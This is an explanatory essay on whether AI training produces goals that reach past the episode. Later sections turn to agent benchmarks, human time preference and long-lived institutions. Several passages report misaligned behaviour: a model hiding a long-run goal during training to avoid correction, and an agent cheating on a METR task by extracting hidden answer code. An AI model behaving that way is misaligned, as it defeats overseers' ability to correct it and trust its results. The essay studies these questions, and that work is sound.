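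The learners in the dilemma adjusted only one or two numbers each, so these results are weak evidence of how often large models behave this way. They do show that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A later post, *Non-myopia stories*, suggests that engineers may act as an outer loop when they compare training runs and keep the settings that worked best. It leaves open whether this selection is strong enough to matter, and Carlsmith expects it to be much weaker than gradient descent. In any case, an outer loop can only compare results that have already arrived, so it can't select directly for concern about an endless future.

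### Myopia and partial agency

AI safety researchers call a system myopic if it gives no weight to consequences beyond the present step or episode. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who developed the idea, described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the question it has been given. He later argued that a short horizon isn't enough for safety. A system whose goal is to make its current forecast come true could predict a bank run because the prediction would cause one, even if its goal covered no other forecast. Hubinger would prefer a system whose objective concerns only its output, not what the output causes.

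Demski treats myopia as a case of "partial agency", in which a system optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others. For example, people who want accurate beliefs normally change their beliefs to fit the world, although they could sometimes change the world to fit their beliefs. A system trained to predict text usually has the same limitation, and Demski's explanation resembles the one for Krueger's rotating learners. Suppose one part of a network gives a slightly worse answer to one question, and this makes the next question easier. Training weakens that part for the worse answer. It then strengthens whichever parts answer the easier question well, including those that did nothing to make it easier. The part that gave the worse answer may therefore be strengthened too little to persist.

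Demski concludes that selection processes produce partial agency by default. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning, which explicitly tracks how actions help later results, so a system can learn to make sacrifices within the period that training covers. He also allows that a network might develop a single planner that controls all its behaviour and could then get the full benefit of its own sacrifices. Such a planner might give short-sighted answers during training while having goals that extend much further.

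In the dilemma with daily gifts, if every day's agent gave 10 points, each one after the first would get 10 instead of 1. A myopic agent misses this gain because each day's decision serves only that day's reward, which makes the agent time-inconsistent in Lattimore and Hutter's sense. Demski has conjectured that no learning set-up can produce an agent that eventually takes every gain of this kind. He calls the conjecture vague and offers, as a reason to doubt it, that an agent that notices such inconsistencies often has a reason to remove them. If so, training might only need to make a system consistent enough that it removes the remaining inconsistencies itself.

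### Goals that extend past the episode

A model can earn full reward in training while pursuing a goal that extends far beyond anything that training measures. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might learn to maximise gold coins over the next ten minutes, the next five years, or all time. As with the chess program trained on single games, all three goals earn the same reward as long as nothing the model does now affects its later coins. Gradient descent responds only to the coins from those ten minutes, so other factors have to determine which goal the model acquires.

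One of these factors may be simplicity, because a goal doesn't automatically come with a time limit. If a model has five minutes to solve a mathematical problem, the natural goal to learn may be "solve this problem", which doesn't make the solution worthless after six minutes. *Non-myopia stories* makes a similar point about an AI that collects stamps, for which "maximise stamps indefinitely" is a simpler goal than one with a deadline of 11:59 pm today. If training favours simpler goals among those that earn equal reward, endless goals could have an advantage over goals with any deadline, even a very distant one. But nobody knows how simple such goals are inside a real network, which may represent them very differently from an English sentence.

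A model may also learn a limit that doesn't correspond to calendar time. During training, it might have a budget of 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens. After training, 100 clicks could take a minute or a month, depending on how quickly other people and systems respond. Carlsmith thinks this makes a model's goals somewhat more likely to extend beyond the episode, because they stay within it only if the limit matches the right length of calendar time.

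Developers sometimes want a model to care about later outcomes. When they train it to be harmless, they want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. They may also reward it for expected rather than observed results. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will bring. The model may then learn to choose features by forecasting user numbers, even though training never uses the actual numbers. It might care about future users or only about the programmer's guess, and if the programmer guesses well, the model will score about the same either way.

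The main argument against expecting training to produce goals that extend beyond the episode is that it penalises them whenever they reduce the reward within it. If the model spent its five minutes writing to mathematicians around the world, the problem might be more likely to be solved eventually, but the model would get no reward. Jessica Taylor makes a similar argument about language models. If a model made worse predictions now so that later text would be easier to predict, gradient descent would tend to remove that habit. This is one of her main reasons for not worrying much that current methods will produce powerful systems with harmful long-term goals. By current methods she meant supervised learning and fairly short-term agents in environments that are easy to simulate. Training on long tasks with real tools fits that description less well.

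Shah argued that we should expect reinforcement learning to produce goals limited to the episode. A commenter objected that a model might learn to value something without learning to stop valuing it when the episode ends. Shah replied that a model with a longer horizon might spend the whole episode learning and making money for later use, in which case it would get no reward and training would select against it.

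These arguments are strong only if training episodes often include a choice between reward now and gains after the episode. Suppose the model with the all-time goal gives up one of its 20 coins whenever this would bring it more coins after the episode. If every episode includes that choice, this model averages 19 coins and the ten-minute model averages 20, so training will probably correct the first model. If only one episode in a thousand includes the choice, the first model averages 19.999 coins. Such a small difference could easily have no effect, and if the choice never comes up, both models average 20.

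Developers can create these choices deliberately by repeatedly offering the model a few coins now or many coins after the episode, and training against choosing the later coins. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method as long as the model doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, a model that wants coins for ever might take the few coins now to stop training from changing its goal. It would then appear to behave exactly like a model with a ten-minute goal.

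Hubinger has argued that this kind of pretence could cause training to lengthen a model's horizon. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps, and loses reward because it passes up the others. If it cares only about today, it will keep choosing blue stamps, and training will eventually correct it. If it wanted blue stamps forever and understood its training, it would have a reason to collect every colour for now to protect its goal. That would earn it more reward today, so gradient descent might extend the goal's horizon instead of correcting the preference for blue.

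The difficulty with this argument is that gradient descent makes small changes, and each one normally has to improve the reward. If training will continue for months, extending the collector's horizon from one day to two probably gives it no reason to pretend. Carlsmith compares this to adjusting the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to his synapses seems likely to make him care above all about the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule out such a gradual shift, because networks have so many parameters that there may be a series of small improvements nobody would think of.

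Carlsmith also has a weak intuition that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode more likely, since a model would get more practice at predicting distant consequences. He admits he finds this hard to justify, and a month-long episode puts no more direct pressure on a model to care about the next trillion years than a five-minute one does. In 2023 he estimated a 25% chance that standard training on varied, long tasks would produce a model that performs well partly in order to gain power later, assuming the model is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. Such a model must have a goal that extends beyond the episode, so his estimate for goals of that kind should be at least as high. In more recent experiments, some language models have reasoned about how training might change them and what would happen afterwards, but this doesn't show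 how far ahead their goals extend.

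## What AI agents do on long tasks

Long tasks may help reveal how far ahead a trained model's goals extend, but a success rate alone isn't enough to tell. An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs step after step. Agents can now work for hours on one project, where many early steps are useful only later. If the project fails, the agent may have lacked the skill, started pursuing something else, or given too little weight to a result so far ahead.

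### What a 16-hour task measures

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the "50% time horizon", the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper put this at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3, and found that the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

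METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% figure is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The length is much shorter under a stricter standard. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours for 80% success.

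METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. So the length of task a model can manage depends heavily on whether a computer can check the answer.

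Figures from inside AI companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Part of the gap probably arises because the benchmark's tasks contain everything needed to solve them. METR's human testers also took longer than an employee would, because they lacked an employee's background knowledge.

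As with the chess program's four-hour game, none of these figures measures how far ahead a goal extends. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent eight times faster would need two hours for a task that takes a human 16 hours, so a goal of finishing that task would extend only two hours ahead.

The agent's goal could have an even shorter horizon. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. An agent that aimed only to fix the next visible fault might do this well for a long time. Success on a long task does show that something keeps later steps consistent with earlier ones, but that could be the model, its written instructions or the notes it keeps.

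Some agents also pursue a high score without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured task length therefore depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating. The cheating suggests that the model was aiming at something other than what the task's designers wanted, but the aim of a high score on that run would explain it, without any goal that extended beyond the run. METR (2026) later tested Claude Opus 5.5 on difficult long tasks and said that its summary did not try to assess the model's alignment.

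### A company with a last day

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives agents a simulated software company to run for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. The run ends early if cash falls below zero. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It pays many costs immediately but may wait weeks for the revenue, and it has to infer customer satisfaction from sales records and social media.

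The researchers ran each of 16 models three times. Only three models ever finished with more than the starting $1 million.

| | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in the best run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.4 million |
| Fixed rules, no language model | – | $15.8 million |

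The fixed rules beat every model, although the comparison slightly favours the rules because the researchers tried many settings and reported the best. They also roughly estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion.

Most of the evidence suggests that the agents struggle because they lack skill. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead far more accurately than three weak models did, and spent more of their advertising money on the channels that worked best. Removing the simulated competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the end date stayed the same. The researchers also cut the simulation to 50 days, which should have helped a great deal if the agents' only weakness was indifference to distant results, but no tested model finished with more cash than it started with. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models coordinate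 decisions poorly even towards a short-term goal, though this may be too harsh because a new company has little time in 50 days to earn back what it spends on finding customers.

On day 469 of its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast its remaining cash. In the forecast, weekly spending on operations falls from $35,000 in week 68 to $14,000 in week 71, the last full week. An agent that wants the most cash on day 500 should make this cut, because customers who leave later can't lower the score, but someone who wanted the company to thrive after that would have less reason to plan it. The model therefore seems to have adopted the time horizon in its instructions. However, one forecast from one run is weak evidence, and it can't show what the model would do without an end date.

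The software around the model also affects how persistently an agent works on a long project, so the same model can appear more or less committed to the result. At the start of each simulated week, the software erased the record of the agent's actions and kept only the instructions and a memory file that the agent could edit. A 500-day run was therefore a series of about 72 shorter sessions, linked by the memory file. When the researchers ran the two strongest models in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own coding tools, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse.

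### When an agent leaves its assigned goal

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tried to measure changes in agents' goals directly. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. Each agent's instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Colleagues and investors sent messages in which they argued for a competing goal, such as profit, but no message directly ordered the agent to switch.

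The researchers sorted the stocks into those that served the assigned goal and those that served a competing goal. They compared the share of its budget that an agent spent on the first group under pressure with the share it spent in a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% without pressure to 60% under pressure, the drift score was 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

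All four models, which date from 2024, drifted under pressure. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly in every case. Without the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. The messages may have revealed an existing preference for cutting emissions rather than created one. Arike and colleagues leave open whether such preferences or differences between the messages explain the result.

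In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit first, as a means, and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards, mostly by failing to sell the profitable stocks they already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. In 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks and was only slightly slow to sell.

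To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions didn't explain it. They restored the messages to the agent but replaced its own earlier replies with random text. Drift grew with the number of random replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of what looked like their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

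The nonsense test also shows that the drift score mixes changed goals with failing competence. An agent that answered nonsense with more nonsense would fail to buy any stocks and get the maximum score, though it had adopted no new goal. The agents' own statements help a little in telling the two apart. At the end of the hardest test, GPT-4o mini usually described a goal that departed from its assigned one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Neither the score nor the statements measure the goal horizon, because an agent that moves from emissions to profit might pursue profit for this quarter or for ever.

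Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for the best of the four they tested. They also studied only goals given in instructions. A goal learned in training might be much more stable, or might drift for other reasons.

### Choosing one step at a time

An agent with an unchanged goal can still ruin a long task by not looking ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for instance, it might go from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. The network always contained a path to the answer, and the researchers changed only how the agent chose its next link, which ruled out most other explanations for its failures.

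The simplest method picked whichever link looked best at each step. Beam search kept several partial paths but still ranked them by how good each step looked. Lookahead simulated a few further steps before choosing. A fourth method, FLARE, simulated three steps ahead by default and used the results to revise its estimates of earlier choices. It then made one move and planned again. The researchers also set traps, links that looked best at first but led to a worse outcome.

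| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced every method to start with the correct link, the methods did about equally well, so the first choice accounted for most of the difference in their performance. These agents had a short planning horizon, but their goal of answering the question stayed the same throughout, so the experiment is no evidence of a short goal horizon.

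The paper also proves that always choosing the highest-scoring step can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one link scores 2 and leads to no later reward, while another scores 1 and leads to a reward of 1,000. The agent takes the first link, and would still take it if the reward were a million. The proof allows scores that ignore future rewards. If the scores were accurate estimates of future reward, like those the mail robot learned from repeated deliveries, choosing the highest-scoring step would be the right policy.

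The paper also makes the broader claim that agents need explicit lookahead while they work. On a set of simulated household tasks, an agent with FLARE, which adds this lookahead, succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a common method without it. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, so training can evidently supply much of the foresight that FLARE adds. The main experiments also used older models, from the LLaMA and GPT-4o families, so the reported trap rates may be too high for current models.

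### Where long runs break down

Even without traps, small errors add up. If each step depends on the last and an agent gets 98% of its steps right, it completes an 8-step task 85% of the time but a 50-step task only 36% of the time. It fails more often on longer tasks even though its goal never changes.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in more than 3,100 runs they collected from models in the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, working on websites, computer systems, databases and simulated robots. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it, so repeating a failed click 50 times doesn't make a task longer. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining tasks. Success usually held up at first and then fell sharply, at very different lengths in the four areas. The drop came after slight extensions for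 web agents and later for database agents.

A language model sorted the failures into seven types. Misread instructions, bad plans, undetected changes in the environment and the build-up of earlier mistakes made up 72.5%. The other 27.5% came from lost memory, false assumptions and what the researchers call catastrophic forgetting, where an agent neglects a condition that is still in the text available to it. In one example, a shopping agent filters for new products and much later puts a refurbished one in the basket. On 40 failed runs, the model's labels agreed closely with those of a human expert, though two human experts agreed less closely with each other.

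Nearly all of this describes failures of competence. The forgetful shopper is harder to classify, because an agent that had stopped caring whether the product was new would do the same thing. A reminder would help tell the two apart, because an agent that still had the goal should go back and change the basket. None of the seven types covers an agent that understands the task but doesn't value its distant result, so any such case would have been counted as another type. The study therefore can't show that short goal horizons are rare.

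### Does skill at long tasks require wanting?

In 2023 AI systems were poor at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, argued that year that these were more or less the same fact. He used "wanting" to mean that a system keeps turning back towards a target whatever obstacles it meets, not that it has a feeling.

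His reason was that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. If a biologist intends to run 20 experiments, each with ten possible results, a complete plan would need up to 10²⁰ branches. Something has to choose each experiment after the last result arrives, while still aiming at the same discovery. Soares thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to succeed at such tasks without more of this behaviour. He added that the system need not want what it was trained to pursue.

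Paul Christiano replied that a system could be good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. People could ask again whenever something unexpected happened, and the system would answer the same question about Y just as well. They could therefore change what the system pursued by changing the question. Arguments about AI risk, by contrast, rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants.

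Ryan Greenblatt accepted that there would be some wanting, but doubted that it had to be long-run. He thought the difference mattered a lot for how dangerous a system would be. He pointed out that a system such as a company or a language-model agent can achieve long-run goals even if none of its working components wants any long-run result. CEO-Bench fits this description well. The model in any one session might want only to do that week's work as instructed, and the instructions and memory file would still direct the work towards day 500.

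A supporter of Soares's view can answer that the danger comes from the whole system, whichever part contains the goal. When a model, a memory file and a loop run a simulated company, the system does keep steering towards cash. Developers also have reasons to let the model handle more obstacles by itself, because asking people at every step is slow. Both points seem right, but they concern how persistently a system pursues a goal, not how far into the future that goal extends. GPT-5.6 Sol's search for hidden answers shows a system getting round obstacles, but a goal that ended with the test would be enough to explain it.

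In the same discussion, one participant forecast that AI would write novels as good as those in a typical bookshop without becoming generally goal-directed. Another objected that nobody had said how to measure whether an AI is generally goal-directed, which was what they disagreed about.

An experiment could measure at least the horizon. Researchers could have models of increasing skill each run the CEO-Bench company, with cash on day 500 as the score, and tell every agent that the company will continue afterwards. For half the agents, money spent on research in the last month before day 500 would make the company much richer by day 1,000. For the other half, it would achieve nothing. Everything up to day 500 would be the same for both groups. If more skilled models spent more in the first group than in the second, and the difference grew with skill, models would seem to gain long-run goals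 as they get better at long tasks. If the difference stayed at zero while skill rose, Greenblatt's view would look more plausible.

Some agents might spend the money because they guess that their user would like the company to do well, so the instructions would have to state that nobody wants anything from the company after day 500. Researchers could also replace the instructions and the memory file halfway through, and compare the agent with one that had the new goal from the beginning. If the two behaved alike, the old goal was probably stored in the replaced text. If agents with quite different assigned goals all kept setting money aside for the same unassigned purpose, that purpose would more likely come from the model. A model that recognised the test could still hide such a purpose, so finding none would tell researchers less about the most capable models than about others.

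## Whether humans, evolution and organisations pursue long-run goals

People finish projects that take decades, which might suggest that a goal can extend far into the future. A sceptic can reply that humans are motivated by drives that act within minutes or days, such as hunger, tiredness, affection and the wish for approval. On this view, a career or a cathedral is just the combined result of many such drives. Economists have tested part of this claim by measuring how much less people care about a reward when it comes later.

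### Present bias

The economist David Laibson used the best-known formula for human impatience to study saving in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. The formula gives a reward now a weight of 1 and a reward t days from now a weight of βδᵗ. Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, like γ, and β is a number below 1 that lowers the weight of every later reward.

Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Then 110 tomorrow is worth only 77 today, so a person takes 100 today. If the same amounts are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 70 and 77, and the person plans to wait for the 110. On day 30 the 100 is immediate, and the person takes it after all. Laibson points out that people who make such time-inconsistent choices have a reason to restrict their future options, for example by keeping savings in an asset they can't sell immediately.

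Present bias makes people break their plans, but it does little to shorten their horizon, which depends on δ. β reduces the weight on tomorrow and on a day fifty years away by the same 30%. In the example, δ is 1, so the weights never fall any further and the horizon is endless. If δ is 0.99, a β of 0.7 shortens the effective horizon only from 459 steps to 458.

In *Working Over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger measured present bias for work and for money in the same people. Over several weeks, participants at the University of California, Berkeley, transcribed blurred Greek letters and played short games of Tetris. In the first week, they divided these tasks between the second and third weeks, at exchange rates that changed from one choice to the next. In the second week, with some of the work due that day, they divided the tasks again. They then had to carry out one of their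 choices from the two weeks, selected at random. Everyone who finished received the same $100 in week seven, so the choices affected only the amount and timing of the work.

On average, the 80 people in the main analysis assigned 26.6 tasks to the earlier date when they chose a week ahead and 24.1 when they chose on the day itself. The researchers estimate β at about 0.89 for work and between 0.97 and 0.99 for cash, which is close to no bias. A person's β for work did not predict their β for cash.

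We learn much less about δ from this experiment. The daily estimate for work was 1.000, with a standard error of 0.004. If the true value were 0.996, a task a year away would keep only 23% of its weight, compared with all of it at 1. Augenblick and colleagues warn against extending an estimate based on one-week delays to other delays.

### What the experiments measure

Most of this research asks people to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, found this method in more than 60% of the papers they surveyed, but they doubt that it measures impatience, because people rarely spend money as soon as they receive it. Someone who can borrow at 5% a year should wait for the later sum if it is larger by more than 5% a year, however impatient they are, because they can borrow money to spend in the meantime.

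Food is harder to borrow against. In a 1998 experiment described by Cohen and colleagues, Read and van Leeuwen offered people a choice of healthy and unhealthy snacks. People picked an unhealthy one 51% of the time when they would eat it a week later, and 83% of the time when they would eat it immediately.

Some apparent impatience about money comes from mistakes in arithmetic. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value delayed payments, and also immediate payments described awkwardly, such as "$50 shrunk 12 times" by 4% each time, which is worth about $31. People undervalued the immediate payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, which is the same pattern they show with real delays. Fitting Laibson's formula to the answers about immediate payments gave a β of 0.85. The overvaluation suggests that some apparent patience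 about distant rewards is also a mistake.

This criticism doesn't explain all the evidence for present bias. Enke and colleagues find that the mistakes don't distort experiments that move both dates back by the same amount, and the Berkeley comparison between choosing a week ahead and choosing on the day has a similar design. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles and found present bias on average, with wide variation between studies and modest signs that researchers over-reported it.

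The Berkeley figure may be too low. Each choice participants made on the day had only a 9% chance of counting, and Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias over work when the consequence was certain. It is less clear how much present bias matters outside the laboratory. According to Cohen and colleagues, measures of time preference nearly always explain less than 5% of the differences between people in real decisions that trade the present against the future.

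### What home buyers pay for the distant future

House prices give some evidence of how people value the next century, which a few weeks of laboratory experiments can't show. In England, Wales and Singapore, a buyer can own a home permanently, as a freehold, or for a fixed term such as 99 or 999 years, as a leasehold. A freehold home and an otherwise identical leasehold home are equally useful until the lease ends, so the difference in price is what buyers pay today for owning the home after that date.

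Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared these prices using records of residential sales in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013 and in Singapore from 1995 to 2013. To compare like with like, they estimated statistically how much features such as size and location add to a price. In their simplest model, rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at a rate r, so a lease of T years is cheaper than a freehold by a fraction e^(−(r − g)T) of the freehold price. The last column of the table shows what this formula gives if r − g is 2% a year.

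| Years left on the lease | How much less buyers pay than for a freehold | Formula with r − g = 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10–15% | 13.5% |
| 125–150 | 5–8% | 5–8% |
| More than 700 | No difference | Less than 0.0001% |

Rents grow by only about 0.5% a year after inflation, and Giglio and colleagues conclude that households discount payments more than 100 years away at less than 2.6% a year. This is surprisingly low because housing as a whole returns 7–9% a year. Even with a return of 6.5% and rents growing at 2%, the formula gives a 100-year lease a price only about 1% below that of a freehold. The researchers infer that people discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future.

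Buyers therefore give substantial weight to income that will arrive after their own deaths, but their horizon appears to be centuries long rather than endless. At a constant 2%, the first 230 years account for 99% of a freehold's value. A 700-year lease then costs as much as a freehold because buyers give almost no weight to income after the lease ends.

The price gap might have causes other than the length of ownership. Lower quality doesn't seem to be one, because tenants pay the same rent for leasehold homes as for freehold ones. Banks may be reluctant to lend on leases with only 50 to 70 years left, which would make a 100-year lease harder to resell within a few decades. But Giglio and colleagues reply that the gap remains substantial even at 200 years, when that problem is more than a century away. Leaseholders in England and Wales have the right to buy extensions, but this should make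 leases more valuable and narrow the gap.

Buyers might also simply like owning a freehold. Giglio and colleagues reject this because freeholds cost no more than leases of over 700 years. But later research on Singapore condominiums weakens their argument. It found that freeholds typically sell for 3–5% more than 999-year leases and 15–20% more than 99-year leases. The researchers see this as a sign of great patience. In the simple formula, though, a 4% premium over a 999-year lease requires r − g to be only about 0.3% a year. A preference for the label "freehold" seems at least as likely an explanation as concern for rents more than 999 years away. If the same preference accounts for 3–5 points of the premium over 99-year leases, most of that premium still needs another explanation.

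A larger problem is that prices don't show how far ahead anyone's goals extend. A buyer who plans to sell in ten years can pay more for a freehold without caring about the next century, as long as the next buyer will also pay more for it.

### Lives with a single purpose

Some people organise their lives around one lasting objective, such as eradicating a disease or keeping a language alive. This is stronger evidence of a long goal horizon than a house purchase, provided that the person optimises the objective. That means wanting it for its own sake, guarding against losing interest in it, looking for better ways to achieve it, and letting it guide choices outside any one role. A surgeon might work sixty hours a week to save patients but never ask whether a different job or a donation would save more people. The surgeon's concern is real but limited to a role, so it does not meet this standard.

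Some people meet the full standard, though probably not many, and they can lose the goal through illness or a change of belief. They are also hard to tell apart from people who mainly want to think of themselves as devoted to a cause. The difference shows only when the cause and the self-image conflict, for example when the most useful work is dull and nobody will ever hear of it.

People can keep many lifelong commitments without planning far ahead. An honest judge tries to act well in each case, with no date after which honesty stops mattering. But the judge isn't trying to maximise the number of honest decisions made over a lifetime, and wouldn't take one bribe to fund a campaign that prevented ten others. Someone who wanted to maximise their total number of happy days would live differently. If they thought medicine might one day extend life without limit, they should treat the next few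 decades mainly as a chance to survive until then.

### Endorsing a goal and optimising it

Henry Sidgwick made a classic case for caring about the distant future as much as the present. He argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the time at which someone lives can't affect the value of that person's happiness. But he accepted that we may reasonably give less weight to effects that are less likely to happen, since we are less certain how our actions will affect later generations, or whether those generations will exist.

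In 1928 Frank Ramsey turned the idea into an objective for a nation's saving. He called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones, and blamed the habit on a weak imagination. To avoid an infinite total, Ramsey assumed a highest attainable level of well-being, which he called Bliss, and asked how a nation could minimise its total shortfall from Bliss over all future time. This shortfall is finite if the nation approaches Bliss quickly enough.

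Under Ramsey's rule, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. The example is his own, and he admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. A reader who finds his argument convincing but goes on saving £50 endorses a long-run goal without optimising it.

The Berkeley experiment shows the same gap over a single week. Before the second round of work, participants could decide whether the choices they made a week ahead or those they made on the day would be more likely to count. When this was free, 59% favoured the earlier choices. They were mostly the people who needed the restraint, having previously cut the work due that day by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the others. But when favouring the earlier choices cost 25 cents, 91% preferred to stay flexible. Augenblick and colleagues are wary of reading much into the prices, because they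 didn't design the question to detect small differences. Still, many people seem to approve of their more patient plans without being willing to pay much to protect them.

Economists who study climate policy face this gap on a larger scale. Giglio and colleagues recount that Nicholas Stern based his 2007 call for immediate action on a very low discount rate, which he defended on ethical grounds. William Nordhaus objected that private capital returns 4–6% a year, so people evidently don't value the future that highly. The rate from house prices lies between the two. It can't settle the dispute, because Stern's argument is about how much people should care about later generations, and prices measure only what people will pay.

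### What evolution selected for

If a person cares about the distant future, that concern can't have come directly from natural selection, which works generation by generation. Suppose a gene causes its carriers to have 1% fewer children than everyone else but hugely benefits their descendants a thousand generations later. By then, the ratio of carriers to everyone else would have fallen to about 1/23,000 of its starting value, and in most populations the gene would have died out before the benefit arrived.

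The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides drew a related conclusion about individuals, describing them as "adaptation-executers" rather than maximisers of fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. A taste for sugar, for example, helped people find ripe fruit when food was scarce. People still act on that taste even when it makes them ill, and they enjoy sex while using contraception. A man whose goal was to have as many descendants as possible would probably donate often to sperm banks. People evolved a collection of drives that used to serve reproduction, but hardly anyone treats reproductive success itself as the final goal.

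This supports the sceptic's account of where human motives come from, but it doesn't show that those motives must stay short-term. Carlsmith points out that evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected for or against anyone based on the effects of their actions a trillion years later. Yet some people try to influence what happens on that timescale, which he offers as a precedent for AI training.

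The sceptic might answer that these people are still executing adaptations, such as a desire for the approval of friends who share their views. That could well explain how they acquired the goal, but a goal's origin doesn't limit how far ahead it extends. A mathematician who took up the subject to impress a teacher may end up caring about theorems. To support the stronger claim, the sceptic would have to show that people stop caring about the distant future whenever doing so no longer brings approval.

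Evolution proves that goals with no end date are possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are. Only a small minority of humans seem to have tried to shape the very distant future. Evolution gave them the ability to reason about times they would never see, but they usually adopted the goal later, through language and argument. They also still eat, rest and look after their children. Nobody is known to have let a trillion-year goal override every other drive, so humans are better evidence that an agent can hold an endless goal than that such a goal can control everything it does.

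### A foundation with no end date

An organisation can outlast the people whose drives and changes of mind would otherwise end a project. The Nobel Foundation is a good example because Alfred Nobel wrote down its goal. His will of 1895, which sets no final year, directed his executors to invest his fortune in safe securities and distribute the income every year as prizes to those who had most benefited humanity in the preceding year.

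The people who choose Nobel Prize winners work on an annual cycle. Most nominations close at the end of January, and winners are announced in October and receive their prizes on 10 December. A committee member who cared about nothing after that date could do the job well. Nobel's will refers to the preceding year, but the committees have come to often honour discoveries that are decades old, because it can take that long to see which ones mattered.

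The Nobel Foundation's board is responsible for making sure there is money for future prizes. For its first half-century it invested mostly in bonds and similar assets, and by 1950 inflation and taxes had cut the real value of a prize to less than half its 1901 level. In 1953 the Swedish government allowed it to invest much more freely in shares, and by 1991 the prizes had regained their original real value. In 2012 the board cut each prize from 10 million to 8 million kronor because returns over the previous decade hadn't covered the prizes and running costs.

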